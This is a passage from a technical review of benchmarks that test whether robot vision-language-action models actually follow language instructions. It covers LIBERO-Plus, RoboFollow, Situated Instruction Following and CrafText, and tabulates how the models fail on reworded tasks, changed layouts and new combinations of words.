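Zhou and colleagues altered LIBERO by rewording instructions with synonyms ("grab" for "pick up"), replacing the task with a different one made from familiar objects and actions, moving the objects, and changing how the objects and surroundings looked. They tested the open-source model OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. The table shows the results for putting the bowl on the stove, a task from the Goal suite, with 50 attempts per condition.

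| Model | Unchanged | Reworded | Different task | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 98% | 98% | 4% | 0% |

Rewording the instruction left average success between 82% and 98% in every suite, but changing the task reduced it to almost zero.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the instruction with "xxx", and a model that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket still made the same movements. It also made them when alphabet soup stood where the dressing had been. They conclude that the models repeat memorised movements and disregard the instruction.

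That fits the salad dressing task, which comes from a suite with zero scene entropy. It can't fully explain the Goal suite, where a robot that ignored the instruction would complete about one task in ten. Models there must use the instruction to choose among ten movements, and they also cope with synonyms. They seem to have learned which movement goes with each instruction, so they have no movement for a new task. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model could put the bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. ALFRED models had similar trouble when Akula and colleagues added a return step.

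Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used harder rewordings in *LIBERO-Plus*. Some include irrelevant details, some replace names with descriptions (a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food"), and others require a little reasoning. They tested ten models on these rewordings and on six other kinds of change. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Original LIBERO | Instruction rewritten | Camera moved |
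|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 15.8% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 71.8% | 4.3% |

On average, the rewritten instructions cost the ten models 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest loss among the seven kinds of change. Fei and colleagues describe the models as largely insensitive to language. A loss of 25 points isn't small, though, and OpenVLA lost almost 50. Strange wording can also disrupt a model that has little use for the words, as it may have done when Akula and colleagues deleted ALFRED's direction words. (The two LIBERO studies probably used different versions of OpenVLA, given how far apart its original scores are.)

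Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success in the Object suite hardly changed. They report a marked drop only in the Long suite. This is puzzling because a robot with a blank instruction should complete about 10% of the tasks in the Goal suite, unless small differences in the starting positions revealed the task.

In the other experiment, they kept an Object scene unchanged but changed the instruction to name a different object already on the table. Success fell almost to zero. When the instruction asked for butter, for example, the robot still picked up the alphabet soup it had learned to pick up in that scene. This is strong evidence that the models were inferring the task from the scene. It doesn't show that they couldn't have learned to use the instruction, because their training for that suite never rewarded doing so. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026)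 published *LIBERO-Plus* at a conference the following year, they dropped from the abstract the claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

### What a high score on reworded instructions is worth

Fei and colleagues turned their changes into a benchmark of 10,030 tests, of which 1,537 have rewritten instructions. The rewritten instructions call for the same behaviour as the originals, so the rewording doesn't affect a robot that ignores the instruction in scenes that reveal the task. The ceilings above and the number of tests in each suite imply that such a robot could pass about 73% of the 1,537.

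Recent scores are higher. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.86% on the rewritten instructions for a model with no training on the altered tasks, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% for another. Both models must be using the instruction to some extent, at least in the Goal suite. But a rise from 73% to 91% is a better guide to how much they use language than a rise from 0%. *RoboSeed* notes that its results don't demonstrate understanding of all language variations.

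More varied training helps with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes and instructions. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score on rewritten instructions rose only from 81.0% to 85.8%.

### RoboFollow's four levels

High scene entropy makes a robot read the instruction, but the robot could still learn each sentence as a label for one movement. Guo and colleagues therefore test at four levels. Suppose the robot has learned to pick up the block to the right of the red ball:

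- L0 keeps the scene and the instruction as they were in training.
- L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the red ball with a green one, so the words now pick out a different block.
- L2 keeps the scene but describes the block as the one to the left of the red cylinder. The robot has met "left" and "red cylinder" in training, but not together.
- L3 changes both the scene and the instruction.

Every movement required in a test also occurs in training, so unfamiliar movements can't explain a failure. The tasks come in four families, which Guo and colleagues call scenes. Scene 1 covers positions, such as "to the right of". Scene 2 covers colour, size, shape and type of action. Scene 3 covers the route an object takes and the direction it faces at the end. Scene 4 covers order, negation and conditions ("if A then do B else do C").

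Guo and colleagues divide each task into as many as three stages and give two scores. The intent score measures whether the robot chooses the right object, place or route, and the execution score measures whether it completes the physical action. A robot that reaches for the right block and drops it still gets credit for intent, but one that successfully picks up the wrong block does not. One fifth of the score depends on the robot stopping when it has finished, which an agent that keeps repeating learned movements would fail to do.

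Nine models were trained on the 3,750 demonstrations. Seven are vision-language-action models and two are world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. The table shows intent scores averaged over the four scenes, and the share of L0 tasks each model completed.

| Model | Intent, L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Completed, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% | 36.1% | 89.9% |
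| ACoT-VLA | 92.7% | 46.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% | 87.9% |
| π0 | 93.6% | 43.5% | 26.7% | 29.8% | 92.5% |
| Motus (world action model) | 67.7% | 29.7% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 58.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 22.0% | 48.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 14.9% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.0% | 6.0% |

The run with an empty instruction confirms that the design works, because π0.5 completed only 6.3% of the L0 tasks in Scene 1, the rate it would get by doing the same one of the 16 tasks every time. OpenVLA-OFT, which completes 97% of LIBERO, did no better here with the instruction than π0.5 did without it. In Scene 2 its execution score was well below its intent score, so some of its failures were physical. Even so, its LIBERO score is clearly a poor guide to how well it does when it has to use the instruction.

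The models that did well at L0 lost much of their intent score at the other levels. In Scene 1, π0 fell from 98.2% at L0 to 0.0% at L1, and five other models also scored zero there. A robot that guessed would sometimes pick the right block, so a score of zero suggests that these robots used the instruction and reliably went to where the block used to be.

Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the models treat instructions as shallow labels. That describes the behaviour well, but little in the training data would have taught them to do otherwise. In Scene 1 the objects always started in the same arrangement, to within one or two centimetres, so "the block to the right of the red ball" and "the block in that spot" fit every demonstration equally well. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested training with more varied layouts. Until someone does, the L1 results show what these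 models learn from one arrangement but are weaker evidence of what they could learn from more varied ones.

A small test on a real robot gave similar results. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. The two sets of instructions weren't matched for difficulty, which may explain part of the drop.

### Remedies that didn't close the gap

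One possible cause is that the language-and-vision part of the model doesn't understand the scene. Guo and colleagues tested this with 20 questions about the objects in Scene 2, their colours and their positions. The language-and-vision part of the trained π0.5 answered 3 correctly. Qwen3-VL, a newer model with four billion parameters, answered 19 correctly, so they built a robot model around it and trained that model on the Scene 2 tasks.

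They tried three other remedies. The first was to keep training the Qwen-based model on questions about images, so that it wouldn't forget how to answer them. The second was LangForce, a training method meant to tie actions more closely to the text. The third was classifier-free guidance, in which the model computes one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. The table gives intent scores for Scene 2, for models trained only on that scene.

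| Version | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5 with guidance at 1.2 | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| π0.5 with guidance at 1.5 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-based model | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-based model, also trained on questions about Scene 2 | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

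The model that could answer almost every question about the scene did worse than π0.5 at every level. Evidently, a model that can identify the red cube may still fail to move the arm to it. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language component, because π0.5 had probably already been trained on far more robot data.

Guidance made things worse even at L0. Guo and colleagues argue that when a scene has 16 possible tasks, the action predicted without an instruction is a guess, so the difference between it and the action predicted with the instruction, which guidance amplifies, is mostly noise. On LIBERO, where the scene usually shows which task is meant, the action predicted without an instruction would be a sensible starting point.

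More data of the same kind didn't help much either. With 50 demonstrations per task instead of 25, all four scores rose by four to six points, which left the gap between L0 and L2 at about 55 points. Longer training raised the L0 score from 86.4% to 93.6% but lowered the L1 score from 79.2% to 75.7%, which would be expected if the model was increasingly overfitting to the arrangement it was trained on.

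### The same request in different situations

RoboFollow's L2 tests keep the scene fixed and change the words. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) does roughly the reverse. The researchers, several of whom had worked on FILM, wanted tasks in which the right response to a request such as "Bring me a cup" depends on what has happened and what the speaker is doing.

The agent first explores a simulated house. Some objects then move without its knowledge, and a simulated person makes a request and gives a hint. There are three kinds of task:

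- In static tasks, the object the agent needs stays where it was. These resemble ALFRED's Pick and Place.
- In moved-object tasks, the person has moved it and hints at where, for instance by saying that they took the cup along and are washing their face.
- In moving-person tasks, the agent has to bring the object to someone who is walking away and has said only roughly where they are going.

If the house has two bathrooms, "I will be in the bathroom" is ambiguous until the person turns towards one of them, and the agent can follow the person to find out which one it is. If there is only one bathroom, following wastes time, and the episode counts as a failure if the agent follows the person for more than 50 steps.

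Min and colleagues tested two modular agents. The first is a version of the ALFRED agent Prompter, adapted to use GPT-3.5 to fill in its plan template. The second, Reasoner, uses GPT-4o to choose each new action based on what the agent has seen. The table gives path-weighted success in unfamiliar test houses, with 40 tasks of each kind.

| Agent | Static | Moved object | Moving person |
|---|---|---|---|
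| Correct plan, perfect vision and grasping | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoner, perfect vision and grasping | 81% | 52% | 38% |
| Prompter, perfect vision and grasping | 56% | 32% | 25% |
| Correct plan, ordinary vision and grasping | 36% | 47% | 55% |
| Reasoner, ordinary vision and grasping | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| Prompter, ordinary vision and grasping | 19% | 7% | 13% |

With perfect vision, both agents did much worse when the plan depended on the situation. A template is enough for static tasks, as in ALFRED, because the plan follows from the request. With ordinary vision, the scores are too low to show much difference between the two agents, and even correct plans often failed.

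In validation with perfect vision, Reasoner succeeded in 75% of the moving-person tasks where the destination was unclear but in only 15% of those where it was clear. For Prompter, the figures were 65% and 4%. Both agents tended to follow the person whether or not they needed to. Some of those failures come from the 50-step rule, since an agent that follows someone needlessly may still deliver the cup. Without such a rule, however, agents could use always following the person as a new shortcut.

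The requests and hints come from a small set of templates, and every task still consists of picking something up and putting it somewhere. An agent could therefore do well with one plan and good rules for where to search, which would fall short of the understanding of intentions that Min and colleagues want.

### New wordings and new goals in CrafText

*CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) uses a game world similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and builds things. The program picks an instruction at random and then generates a new world, so the agent cannot tell from the world which task it has.

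The benchmark has 12 kinds of task, such as building a square or placing one object at a given distance from another. Filling in the details gives 496 goals, and GPT-4 wrote five or six instructions for most of them, 3,924 in all. There are two test sets:

- Paraphrased has goals from training in new words. "Place a stone one block to the left of the furnace" might become a request to put a rock to the west of the kiln.
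- New Objects has new combinations of familiar things. An agent that has placed stones beside a furnace may have to place a furnace four blocks above a stone.

The table shows the share of medium-difficulty tasks that four agents completed. The first two are standard reinforcement-learning agents, one of which also gets a plan that GPT-4 derives from the instruction. FiLM, which is unrelated to the ALFRED agent FILM, lets text adjust how a network processes images. Dynalang learns to predict what it will see and read next.

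| Agent | Training goals | Paraphrased | New Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Standard, with GPT-4's plan | 45% | 35% | 28% |
| FiLM | 43% | 35% | 26% |
| Dynalang | 15% | 5% | 10% |

For the first three agents, new combinations were harder than paraphrases. The plan helped most with the new combinations but lost its advantage on the paraphrases. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 turns unfamiliar wording into plans that differ from those the agent trained with.

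Some of these successes may not depend on reading the instruction. The agents also earned a small reward for each new achievement in the game, such as collecting wood, regardless of the instruction. An agent that pursues every achievement will often complete the instructed task by chance. Achievement tasks had the highest success rates among the training goals, between 55% and 76% for the three better agents, compared with 7% to 17% for tasks that specify an order or a condition. A run with empty instructions, like the one in RoboFollow, would measure how often the agents succeed without them.

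CrafText's goals also follow templates, as ALFRED's do. Each is one of 12 kinds of task with a few blanks for the material, size or position, so an agent could classify the instruction and fill in the blanks. It would need more skill than an ALFRED agent to carry out the plan in a changing world, but not much more to understand the instruction.

### How varied the instructions are

If a dataset repeats the same few sentences, a model can memorise them. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) examines several datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations used to train many vision-language-action models. It measures how often instructions repeat and how much they vary in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure. Fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique, and many followed a template.

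*Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) measures how varied instructions are by counting words instead of sentences. It uses an h-index, a measure better known from rankings of scientists. Here, the h-index is the largest number n for which n different words each appear at least n times in a dataset. Rare words, which a model would have few chances to learn, add little to the score. By this measure, instructions written for videos of everyday human activity were more varied than those in existing robot datasets.

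Varied wording and scene entropy are separate properties. If a scene only ever called for salad dressing, a robot wouldn't need to read the instruction, even if the request were worded a thousand ways. RoboFollow has high scene entropy but little variety in wording, with only 48 template sentences for the 800 demonstrations of Scene 1.

Guo and colleagues tested in Scene 2 whether more wordings would help. Going from one wording per task to five raised π0.5's intent score from 72.8% to 79.0% at L1 and from 41.5% to 53.0% at L3, the largest gain at L3 from any of their changes. At L2, where the robot has to understand a new combination of words in a familiar scene, the score was 31.6% with one wording, 37.8% with three and 32.0% with five, so extra wordings apparently don't teach a model to interpret the parts of a phrase separately.

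### Shortcuts that remain

Each design blocks some shortcuts but not others. The last column lists shortcuts that could still earn a good score, whether or not any current model uses them.

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | Shortcut blocked | Shortcut left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, reworded | Wording | Scene and task | Memorising exact sentences | Taking the task from the scene |
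| LIBERO-Plus, target replaced | Object named | Scene | Taking the task from the scene | Matching the object's name and ignoring the rest |
| RoboFollow, L0 | Task | Scene | Taking the task from the scene | Treating each sentence as a label for a movement |
| RoboFollow, L1 | Layout | Instruction | Going to a memorised place | Learning a whole phrase as the name of an object, where the target itself moves |
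| RoboFollow, L2 | Combination of words | Layout | Memorising whole phrases | Going to memorised places once the words are understood |
| Situated Instruction Following | Positions of objects and people, hints | Pick-and-place plan | Planning from the request alone | One plan with good search rules |
| CrafText, Paraphrased | Wording and world | Goals | Memorising sentences or worlds | Pursuing common achievements |
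| CrafText, New Objects | Combination of objects, world | Kinds of task | Memorising goals | Classifying the task and filling in a template |

Of these, only RoboFollow's Scene 3 requires different procedures for the same object and destination. The robot must move a coloured slab to a given place while passing over one slab or avoiding another, and leave the moved slab facing a certain way. An ALFRED-style check of where the slab ended up would not detect a wrong route, but the intent score includes the route.

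At L1, two of the slabs have swapped places, so the robot must take a new route to "avoid passing over the red slab". π0.5's intent score fell from 85.0% to 66.9%, but the score also covers the choice of slab and the final placement, so it doesn't measure how often the robot took the right route.

The L2 instructions in the printed example describe the same movement in different terms. "Avoid passing over the red slab" becomes "pass over the green slab", and "long side facing right" becomes "short side facing front". π0.5 completed 81.3% of the Scene 3 tasks at L0 and none at L2, where no other model completed more than 2%. Completion in this scene depends on the final placement, not the route, so the models probably failed to infer which way the slab should face. A person would also have to picture the slab, but would then place it the same way as under the L0 instructions.
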